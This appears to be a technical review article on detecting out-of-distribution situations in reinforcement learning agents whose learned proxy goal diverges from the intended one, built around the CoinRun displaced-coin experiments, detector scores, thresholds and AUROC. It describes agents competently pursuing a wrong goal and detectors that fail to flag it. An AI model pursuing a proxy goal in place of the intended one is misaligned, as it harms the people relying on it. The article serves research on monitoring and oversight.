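# Out-of-distribution detection in reinforcement learning agents when a proxy goal and the intended goal diverge

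## Goal misgeneralization and what a detector is asked to notice

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. It is usually meant to warn people before they act on a model's output for an unfamiliar input, because that output may be worthless. In a new situation, a reinforcement learning agent may also keep all its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, one that happened to earn full reward throughout training. Because the behavior looks competent and the inputs may look nearly normal, a detector built to spot strange inputs may not raise an alarm before the damage is done.

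In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment one time step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. Its value function estimates the reward still to come, counting distant reward slightly less than immediate reward. In many game-playing agents, one neural network computes both from the same image; the policy part is called the actor and the value part is called the critic.

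### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform video game, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and moving enemies that kill on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. Software builds every level from a random seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

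In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) later included a revised CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of sixteen procedurally generated games. A policy they trained on CoinRun with masked observations, so that it could not see the game, still averaged about 5 points out of a possible 10. The coin is always to the right, so moving right and jumping presumably earns much of the score, whatever the coin looks like.

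Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of that regularity. They trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin worth 10 points and always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. During training, the intended goal of reaching the coin therefore earned the same reward as the proxy goal of reaching the right-hand wall. For testing, they put the coin at a random accessible place. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Its actor and critic had learned slightly different proxies.

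An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it now and then, so the raw count of collected coins overstates how much the agent pursues them. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the coin invisible and measured how often the agent ran into it anyway. Compared with that baseline, their agent missed a visible coin somewhat less often, even when no training level had a displaced coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and an agent that had a memory, over ten training runs, and found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. So the coin had a weak effect on the first agent's behavior and practically no effect on the second's. This small difference matters for detection because, if the coin has no effect on what an agent does, a detector that reads only the agent's action probabilities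 gets no information about the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and that more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it learned to collect coins wherever they were.

Even when training data is diversified, a detector is useful for the differences that nobody foresaw. In CoinRun, the experimenters knew to vary the coin's position because they had designed the experiment to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues treat anticipating every relevant kind of diversity as a core difficulty with diversifying training data. They also recommend monitoring a deployed model for goal misgeneralization, ideally in time to prevent a catastrophe.

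### Competent failure and ordinary failure

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in a new environment. The correct reward distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which the designers write a flawed reward and the agent scores well on it. The CoinRun agent scores badly in the new environment on the same reward that trained it.

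The word "competent" distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability failure, in which the agent stops behaving sensibly. A CoinRun agent with a capability failure dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the wall. In slides on their paper, Langosco and colleagues cause this failure by changing the contrast of the agent's input images. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which has to visit colored spheres in the right order in a 3D world. During training, a partner knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, the agent gets stuck in one spot. When they swap in a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows it skillfully past every obstacle and collects repeated penalties. It would have done better without that skill, since doing nothing or moving at random would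 usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which compares two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did in an episode. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ if the policy pursues some goal, averaged over many candidate reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ if the policy is a device, meaning a fixed rule from inputs to actions, averaged over many such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

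They checked the test on artificial paths through a small grid. For a path that headed efficiently to the old location of the goal, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis (lower means more probable), which makes goal pursuit almost certain. For a path that imitated capability failure, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of goal pursuit was about 7%. They concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

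Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring out the right behavior. An agent that cannot jump well enough to reach a coin on a high ledge would count as a capability failure, even if it ran purposefully to the wall.

Judging that an agent has misgeneralized its goal requires observing its behavior in the test environment and knowing the intended goal. A detector meant to prevent the failure has less information. It runs during the episode, usually without access to the reward, and its designers don't know what the proxy is. Ideally, it would detect proxy-distinguishing situations, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines as those where some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal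 falls clearly short of the best achievable reward under the intended goal. The paper applies the term to whole levels because it is about choosing training levels, but a whole level is too coarse a unit for an alarm.

### How a score becomes an alarm

An OOD detector scores how much an input or state differs from the training data and flags scores beyond a threshold. To build one for a CoinRun agent, the designers run the trained agent on ordinary levels and record the image, the network's activations, or the action probabilities at every time step. They then fit a score to these records. A very simple score is the distance between the current activations and their average over the training data. Next, the designers compute the score on a fresh batch of ordinary levels and set the threshold at a percentile of the results, say the 99th. During deployment, the detector computes the score at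 each step and raises a flag whenever it exceeds the threshold. The designers decide separately what a flag triggers. It might stop the agent, write a line in a log, or hand control to a mentor, meaning a competent human or policy that takes over when the agent asks for help.

The fresh batch of levels matters because the detector needs to treat a level as familiar even when its arrangement of platforms is new. Every CoinRun level is new in this sense, so a detector that flags such differences is useless. Using levels from training could also set the threshold too low, because those levels may get unusually low scores if the network has partly memorized them.

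A flag on a familiar input is a false alarm. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, 1% of familiar time steps set one off by construction. That sounds tolerable until one counts steps. In a familiar level of 200 steps, the expected number of false alarms is two. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Neighboring frames resemble each other, so real false alarms come in clusters and the true chance is lower, but the direction of the problem is clear. Under the same assumption, holding the chance of any false alarm in such a level to 5% would take a threshold near the 99.97th percentile. (These are illustrative sums, not measurements from any experiment.)

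The percentile fixes the false alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown, because no novel data are used to choose it. A threshold at the 99.97th percentile may miss everything of interest. Researchers therefore often compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a particular threshold. The curve plots the share of novel inputs that the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs that it flags, as the threshold is lowered. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen novel input higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half.

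Suppose a detector gives three familiar frames anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three novel frames scores of 3, 5 and 9. The novel frame has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 performs no better than chance. One well below 0.5 is still informative, but it tends to give novel frames lower anomaly scores than familiar ones.

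AUROC depends on which inputs the experimenter labels as novel. This choice is usually easy for an image classifier, since a picture either comes from the new dataset or does not. It is harder for a CoinRun episode with a displaced coin, because the episode contains hundreds of frames and many of them look like training frames.

### Four moments in an episode

How early a detector can raise an alarm depends on how much of the level the agent sees, and the agent sees only part of the level. According to the *Procgen Benchmark* documentation, each observation is a 64 by 64 pixel image, centered by default on the character instead of showing the full level. Langosco and colleagues built their levels on Procgen and report no change to the view. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows how a narrow view can harm an agent in the original CoinRun. In one of the deaths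 it analyzes, the platform on which the character was about to land had moved out of view, and the network, which had no memory, could act only on what was still visible. Langosco and colleagues' agent also had no memory and received one frame at a time.

At the start of a typical level, then, neither the coin nor the end wall is on the screen, and a test level looks just like a training level. Unless the coin happens to lie near the starting point, no detector that reads observations can beat chance there. After that, four moments matter:

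1. **Sighting:** the displaced coin comes into view.
2. **Divergence point:** the intended goal and the proxy goal first recommend different actions.
3. **Miss:** the agent passes the coin.
4. **Stall:** the agent stands at the wall and the level does not end.

When the agent first sees the coin (the sighting), every object on the screen is familiar and only the arrangement is new, with open ground to the right of the coin where training levels always had a wall. An alarm at this point leaves the mentor every option, but it may be unnecessary. If the coin lies directly on the path, running right serves both goals, so the agent collects the coin by accident and the level ends as the designers wished. Such levels have a sighting but no point at which the two goals require different actions (no divergence point), so stepping in at each of them wastes the mentor's time.

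If the coin is on a ledge above the path, then at some step a player seeking the coin has to jump, while a player seeking the wall has to keep running. That step is the divergence point. An alarm there would be the most useful, because the novelty now affects what the agent should do and the coin is still one jump away. The divergence point has to be defined using only what is on the screen. Otherwise, a coin hidden just above the picture would make the goals diverge before any observation differed from training. An alarm slightly after the divergence point is nearly as good as one on time, as long as the coin is still within reach. Langosco and colleagues discount reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so reaching the coin ten steps late lowers its value by about 1%.

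After the agent has missed the coin, a mentor can often still turn back, since the controls include moving left, but this takes extra steps and means facing the same enemies again. A detector that reads single frames also loses its evidence at this point, because the coin scrolls off the left edge of the screen and leaves only ordinary CoinRun platforms and saws. Its score should therefore return to normal just when the agent has gone wrong. To catch the error here, either the agent or the detector needs a memory of earlier frames.

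When the agent stalls at the end wall, the detector gets new evidence. In training, the wall always had a coin beside it and touching the coin ended the level, so a bare wall and a level that continues are both new. An alarm at this point is probably correct, but the failure has already happened. In CoinRun, a mentor might well still have time to walk back for the coin under the original limit of 1,000 steps (Procgen sets its time limits game by game, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a software library for running such games). A late alarm is worse in the world of colored spheres, where each wrong visit has already reduced the agent's reward. Where pursuing the proxy does something irreversible, an alarm at the stall comes too late to prevent it and can only help document the failure.

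These differences disappear if an experimenter labels every step of a test episode as novel and reports a single AUROC. Suppose the coin comes into view at step 60 and leaves the screen at step 90, and the agent reaches the wall at step 150 and pushes against it until time runs out at step 1,000. Detector A scores every frame that contains the displaced coin above every familiar frame, and is at chance on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.5, or about 0.52. Detector B does the same for frames of the bare wall and is at chance on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.93. Detector B scores much higher even though all its useful alarms come after the failure, when Detector A's could have prevented it. If the experimenter stops recording when the agent reaches the wall, Detector A scores higher, with 0.6 to Detector B's 0.5. An experimenter who wants to measure early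 warning therefore has to report when in the episode the alarms came.

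## Kinds of novelty: appearance, meaning and relevance to the goal

Whether a frame counts as novel depends on which differences from training matter, and most of the vocabulary for such differences comes from image classification. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual division. X stands for the inputs, such as photographs, and Y for the labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The training data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each pairing of input and label. The test data may follow a different one, P′(X, Y).

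In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (P(X) ≠ P′(X)) but the distribution of labels does not (P(Y) = P′(Y)). An example is giving sketches to a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs. In a semantic shift, the distribution of labels changes (P(Y) ≠ P′(Y)), typically because a new class appears, such as airplanes. P(X) changes too, because a new class brings new images. The classifier should still recognize cats in sketches, but it should decline to classify an airplane because neither of its labels is correct. Most research on OOD detection therefore aims to detect semantic shifts and leaves covariate shifts to research on generalization.

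Authors use these terms less consistently than the notation suggests. If a test set has the same kinds of photographs as the training set but twice the share of cats, Yang and colleagues' notation makes this a semantic shift because P(Y) has changed, even though nothing in the set is new. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) instead uses p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. If p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not, only the inputs have shifted. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift in the same way, reserves "semantic" for new classes, and classifies changes in the label distribution separately as label shift.

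Other definitions of semantic and covariate shift conflict. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, with an unknown bicycle as an example of semantic shift and nightfall of covariate shift. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) instead calls a shift semantic if it alters the coarse, low-frequency content of an image, and covariate if it alters the fine detail. Nightfall darkens the whole picture, so it would seem to be semantic by that definition. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that such ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

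The conditional version suits agents best because "correct response" can replace "label", but someone still has to define the correct response.

### An agent has no labels

In classification, the labels determine which differences matter. A person who gives a sketch and a photograph the same label is treating the difference between them as irrelevant. A CoinRun agent's training data consist of images, actions and rewards, and nobody has labeled any frame "go for the coin" or "go for the wall". Labeling each frame with its best action would not solve this, because the best action depends on the goal, which the training data don't specify.

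Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, identify the missing label space as the main obstacle to carrying the terms over. They start from the standard description of an agent's environment, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(S′|S, A) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. They then define three tasks:

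- Sensory anomaly detection looks for changes to the observations the agent receives, such as noise from a faulty camera, that leave the workings of the environment alone.
- Semantic anomaly detection looks for changes to the transition function, such as a change in gravity.
- Generalized OOD detection looks for changes of either type.

Their example of both at once is a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where the ice obscures the cameras and also makes the road slippery. By their account, Danesh and Fern had already drawn the same line under the names "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies, while Haider and colleagues had reserved "out-of-distribution" for changed dynamics, which left no name for corrupted observations. The proposal brings order to a field whose test environments mostly add noise or alter the physics. (Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, looks for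 noise whose pattern over time has changed.)

### Why the displaced coin fits badly

A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level is neither a sensory nor a semantic anomaly in this scheme. The agent's observations are accurate. Gravity, the enemies and the rule that touching the coin ends the level all work as before, so the transition function is unchanged. The level's starting state is different, but the four-part description above does not include the probability of each starting state.

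The terms from classification are little better at describing this case. The level contains no new class of object, so there is no semantic shift. It does meet the conditional definition of covariate shift, because the mix of frames has changed but the correct response, meaning the action that best serves the goal, still follows the same rule. If the goal is to reach the coin, "head for the coin" was correct in training and is still correct. If the goal is to reach the wall, the same is true of "head for the wall". The displaced coin is therefore a covariate shift under both goals, and the definition does not capture the fact that the two rules now call for different actions. Covariate shift is also the kind of change that designers usually want a model to handle without flagging it.

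Yang and colleagues make an exception for game-playing agents. If an agent by design cannot transfer to other environments, they suggest that "distribution" should mean the distribution of inputs, and that the agent should refuse to act whenever P(X) ≠ P′(X). Under this rule, the agent would refuse to act when the coin is displaced, but also after a harmless change of wallpaper.

The displaced coin fits better as a contextual anomaly, something ordinary in itself but odd in its surroundings, like a summer temperature in January. Only the relation between coin and wall is new, so a detector that registers which objects are on the screen and what they look like may detect nothing unusual. Yang and colleagues leave contextual anomalies out of their survey, noting that they often arise in time-series tasks. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut hypothesizes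 that established detectors did poorly in CoinRun because a small yellow object changing its location is a subtler kind of shift than the OOD literature typically studies.

### Novelty that matters to the goal

Goal-relevant novelty is a difference from training that makes the intended goal and the proxy recommend different actions. To state this more exactly, let x be what is on the screen, let A(x) be the set of actions that serve the intended goal best, and let B(x) be the set that serves the proxy best. The goals diverge at x if the two sets have no action in common:

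A(x) ∩ B(x) = ∅

The definition uses sets because several actions are often about equally good. If the agent can jump for the coin now or two steps later with almost the same return, running right for one more step still serves both goals. Discounting slightly reduces the return after any delay, so in practice each set should include actions within a small margin of the best. At the divergence point for a coin on a ledge, A(x) contains only "jump" and B(x) contains only "run right".

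Relevance in this sense also depends on the training data. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, so running to the wall no longer guaranteed the reward and the wall-seeking proxy no longer fitted the training data. For that agent, a coin in the middle of a level is still a new arrangement, but it does not introduce the difference between the intended goal and the wall-seeking proxy that caused the original failure, because training already included cases where the two differed.

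Appearance and relevance can vary independently, which gives four cases in CoinRun:

| | The goals recommend the same action | The goals recommend different actions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar appearance | Old background, coin at the wall: no alarm needed | Old background, coin on a ledge halfway along: likely miss |
| Unfamiliar appearance | New background, coin at the wall: false alarm | New background, coin on a ledge halfway along: alarm, but possibly only because of the background |

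A detector of unfamiliar appearance distinguishes the rows of this table, but a mentor needs an alarm that distinguishes the columns. The detector raises false alarms when the background is new but the coin is still at the wall, and it misses cases where the background is old but the coin has moved. An alarm at a new background may still be useful because an unfamiliar image can also cause a capability failure, but it gives no information about the goal.

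When a level has a new background and also separates the proxy goal from the intended goal, a detector that responds only to the background will flag it, and the result will look like successful detection of goal misgeneralization. To rule this out, an experimenter has to test each change separately.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two kinds of success can differ. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 levels, of which 900 are ordinary, 70 have only a new background, 20 have only a displaced coin that makes the goals diverge, and 10 have both. The detector flags 95% of levels with a new background and 1% of the rest. It raises about 85 alarms, fewer than 10 of them in the 30 levels where the goals diverge. Most alarms are therefore useless, and the detector misses about two-thirds of the dangerous levels, although it would score very well on a test of telling new backgrounds from old ones.

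Image classifiers show the same pattern. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), leading detectors meant to find new classes relied too heavily on covariate shift, so they could easily mistake familiar classes in an unfamiliar style for novel ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports a more extreme case in classifiers trained on images from a single domain. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector using a distance score from the paper's "teacher" network wrongly accepted as familiar only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of novel images from the same domain.

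In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Plaut (2024) studied the displaced coin directly and found that CoinRun detectors based on the agent's internal state triggered requests for help only after the agent had made mistakes.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guerin, Delmas and colleagues propose judging a monitor by how well it catches the model's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. Their experiments show that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results does not identify the best one for catching errors. Their criterion is close to goal relevance but broader, because it also covers errors made while pursuing the intended goal, such as falling into a pit on the way to the coin.

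### The "wrong questions" argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that tuning cannot fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Some of these detectors measure whether an input's features, the activations of the network's penultimate layer, are far from those of the training inputs. Others use the network's outputs to measure whether it is unsure which known label to assign. Neither measurement establishes whether the input came from a different distribution. Because a classifier is trained only to tell its existing classes apart, it need not learn features that would reveal a new class.

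In their simplest demonstration, they trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a detector based on feature distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Nothing in training had required the network to tell a dog from a cat. A CoinRun agent is in a similar position, since nothing in its training required it to tell a coin from the wall beside it. (This parallel is an inference, as Li and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning agents.)

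They next tried to measure how much of the error came from the network and how much from the detector. For four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, labelled as such. Even this "oracle", which had information no real detector has, could not cleanly separate the two on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might make better use of the features.

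Irrelevant features can obscure useful ones in a distance score. When Li and colleagues restricted the score to the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given set of novel images from familiar ones, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires examples of the novelty to be detected. For CoinRun, this suggests that a distance score could miss a displaced coin even if the agent's activations encode the coin's position, because ordinary variation in platforms and enemies would mask the change.

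Detectors based on a network's outputs both reject familiar images and accept novel ones. Familiar photographs that contain several labeled objects lower a network's confidence, and the detectors separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also had as much confidence on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as on familiar images. Across 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, these detectors accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

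The paper also examines the usual remedies:

- Larger networks help slowly. One pretrained on internet-scale data still had an "irreducible" error above 5% on a hard test.
- Ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty become less useful as familiar data accumulate, because the models grow more certain while novel inputs remain just as possible.
- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most tests of new classes, but cost over 10 percentage points of accuracy on familiar classes with an altered appearance.
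- An extra "anything else" class works only for novelties that resemble its examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines recognized bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice.

Modeling the probability of the inputs directly does not solve the problem either, and a one-dimensional example from the paper shows why. Suppose that familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel data one with mean 2 and variance 1. The best possible score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

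log p(x | novel) − log p(x | familiar) = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2

The score rises with x, so larger values are more likely to be novel. A perfect model of the familiar data instead gives low probability to everything far from 0, so it treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2. The AUROC works out to about 0.92 for the ratio and only about 0.86 for the perfect density model. Closing the gap requires information about what the novel data look like, which a model of the familiar data doesn't contain.

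Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. In goal misgeneralization, a perfect detector of this kind would catch the displaced coin, but it would also raise a false alarm for every new background with the coin at the wall.

Later work on image classifiers mostly supports their diagnosis. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to them and describes its finding as complementary. It traces part of one benchmark's poor results to a faulty test, in which the supposedly novel set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some failures therefore come from the benchmark, but the correction does not affect the gap that Li and colleagues found on clean data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), another benchmark, compared 21 detectors on supervised networks. With thresholds set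 to accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of detector and network accepted most of the novel ones.

### Whether relevance requires knowing the goal

Detecting novelty by its relevance to the goal may look circular, because someone has to know the intended goal to say where it diverges from the proxy. Designers who could specify the intended goal that well could presumably train the agent on it and would not need a detector.

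Experimenters who move the coin know both goals, so they can mark where the goals diverge in every episode and measure whether a detector's score rises there. A deployed detector has to work without that knowledge, which is harder.

A detector doesn't need to know which of two goals is right to detect that they disagree. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes the problem as one of two reward functions that agree on every training level and differ only on the test levels. A detector that had both could compare the actions they recommend at each step and ask a mentor for help when those actions differ. The mentor would then tell it what the designers meant.

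Plaut illustrates the underlying ambiguity with a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, then finds a vase in the way during deployment. Its training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The robot cannot determine which is correct by analysing those data, but if it considered all three possibilities, it would have a reason to stop and ask.

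It is difficult to decide which candidate goals the detector should include. "Reach the coin, but stand still if the background is purple" also earns full reward on every training level that has no purple background. If the detector includes every goal that fits the training data, some of them will disagree about almost any new frame, so all novelty becomes goal-relevant and the distinction between the table's columns disappears. If the list is so short that it omits the intended goal, the remaining candidates may all agree and be wrong, and the detector will raise no alarm. Someone has to limit the list to goals the designers might plausibly have had in mind, which can't be done from the training data alone. The objection therefore holds for a detector built only from training data, but not for one that starts from a short list containing the intended goal.

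Ordinary anomaly detection also depends on its designers' purposes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog" detector, whose designers must decide that French and American hot dogs both count as normal before they can define an anomaly. In classification, people encode that decision in thousands of labels. The reward in CoinRun was meant to encode the designers' purpose in the same way, but it never distinguished between the two goals.

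## Novelty scores computed from a single trained agent

The simplest detectors need only the trained agent and a record of its play on ordinary levels. At each time step, the agent's network converts the image into a list of activations, computes one number per action from them, and converts those numbers into probabilities. A detector can compute its score from the activations or from the per-action numbers.

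### Scores from the action probabilities

The last layer of the network gives each action a raw number called a logit. If z_a is the logit of action a, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here s is the current observation and the sum runs over all the actions. Four common scores are:

- **Maximum probability**, the largest π(a | s). Low values count as novel.
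- **Maximum logit**, the largest z_a. Low values count as novel.
- **Entropy**, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. High values count as novel.
- **Energy**, −log Σ_a exp(z_a). High values count as novel.

Suppose an agent can run right, jump or stand still, and the logits for these actions are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so running right has a probability of about 0.94. The entropy is 0.27, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three actions, and the energy is −4.07. Now suppose the coin appears on a ledge above the agent. If the policy ignores the coin, the logits and all four scores stay the same, so no threshold on any of the scores can separate this frame from the same frame without the coin.

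The maximum softmax probability score comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also cautions that a softmax probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence. Detectors therefore compare it with its usual values on familiar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says the 2016 paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline that was still hard to beat.

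Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to each logit in the example leaves the probabilities and the entropy as they were, but raises the maximum logit to 14 and lowers the energy to −14.07. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a classifier's top probability was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a novel one, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The three quantities are related by a simple identity:

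log(maximum probability) = maximum logit + energy

The log of the maximum softmax probability is the sum of the maximum logit and the energy. Familiar images tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so the two partly cancel and the maximum probability loses information.

It is less clear that the level of the logits is informative in an agent. If training depends on the policy only through its probabilities, it never directly rewards or penalizes adding a constant to every logit. The same is true of ordinary classifiers, though, and the level turned out to be useful there. *TriScore* (2026) identifies a related problem in classifiers, where some classes get larger logits on all familiar data, regardless of the image's content, and this distorts the energy. It proposes subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy. An agent that spends most of its time running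 right could well have a similar bias toward that action.

Designers can also fine-tune a network so that its energy is low on familiar data and high on a set of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the two sets, so the choice of outliers matters here too.

Trinh and Plaut had the agent request help when a score crossed a threshold, which they set using percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels. They tested the maximum probability, the maximum logit, the entropy, and the probability and logit of the action the agent sampled, and found no significant difference between the five in CoinRun.

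Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, also use the margin between the two highest probabilities as a score, which is 0.89 in the example. To choose the threshold, they have a deliberately undertrained agent play training levels with the fully trained agent as its mentor. They try every tenth percentile and keep the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for asking for help. For the energy score, they define confidence as the negative log-sum-exp and say that the agent asks for help when confidence is low. Taken literally, this would make the agent ask for help on the most familiar inputs.

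All of these scores are computed from the same logits, and the ones based on probabilities measure indecision between actions. Indecision is often harmless. On flat ground, running and jumping may work equally well, and the logits might be 4, 4 and 0. The maximum probability then falls to 0.50 and the entropy rises to 0.74, so both suggest novelty although nothing is wrong. The energy falls to −4.70, which suggests the frame is more familiar than before.

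An action score can give a useful warning by rising at the divergence point if the policy has learned something of both goals. For example, if the policy had learned to pursue both the coin and the wall, a coin on a ledge might raise the logit for jumping to 3.5, which would lower the probability of running right to 0.62. But a policy that has learned only to reach the wall can be as confident in its actions as one that has learned only to reach the coin.

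### Scores from the latent representation

The other family of scores uses f(s), the list of activations in the policy's penultimate layer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a method from image classification that measures how far f(s) lies from its usual values. They run the trained agent, group the recorded steps by the action it chose, and compute the mean μ_a and the covariance matrix Σ_a of the activations in each group. The covariance matrix describes how much the activations vary and which of them vary together. The score of a new state is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest group:

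M(s) = min_a (f(s) − μ_a)ᵀ Σ_a⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_a)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to shifts in directions where familiar activations vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated directions have variances of 4 and 0.25. A shift of 1 from the mean adds 1²/4 = 0.25 to the squared distance along the first direction and 1²/0.25 = 4 along the second, or sixteen times as much.

This property should help detect the displaced coin. If some direction encoded the gap between the coin and the wall, activations would hardly have varied along it during training when both were on the screen, so even a small shift along it would add a lot to the score. But if the network computes the same activations with and without the coin, moving the coin adds nothing to the score.

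Variation in other directions can hide even a real shift in one direction. If the activations in a group follow a normal distribution in p dimensions, the squared distance to that group's mean follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, and Zhang and colleagues take their threshold from that distribution. With 50 dimensions, a familiar state has an average squared distance of 50, and the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 67.5. Adding 4 to the squared distance would seldom raise an alarm. A state at the average distance would need a change of about 4.2 standard deviations in a single direction to reach the threshold. With 512 dimensions, the size of the layer in Zhang and colleagues' agents, it would need a change of more than 7 standard deviations.

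Reducing the number of dimensions lowers that threshold but can remove the relevant direction. Zhang and colleagues compress the activations to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance and is therefore likely to drop a relation that stayed fixed throughout training.

The method was tested on agents trained to play six Atari games. Half the test frames were ordinary. The rest had random noise added, had tiny perturbations computed to change the agent's action, or came from a different game. The plain Mahalanobis score classified at least 88% of frames correctly in every test with computed perturbations. In eight of the twelve tests with frames from another game, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. So a frame that looks completely different to a person can still produce activations within the usual range, while a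 tiny change computed to alter the agent's action moves them far outside it.

A robust version, which fits the mean and covariance to the most tightly packed subset of the records, was more than 80% accurate in ten of the same twelve tests. The records contained no abnormal frames, so the gain probably came from a tighter fit, which increases all distances and pushes more frames over a fixed threshold. If so, some of the plain score's failures were due to a badly placed threshold. The theoretical threshold was imperfect for the robust version too. On the racing game Enduro, the robust version was 95.9% accurate with frames from either of two other games. If it caught all the foreign frames, it flagged about 8% of ordinary ones instead of the intended 5%. The theoretical threshold assumes a normal distribution, which a percentile computed from fresh levels does not require.

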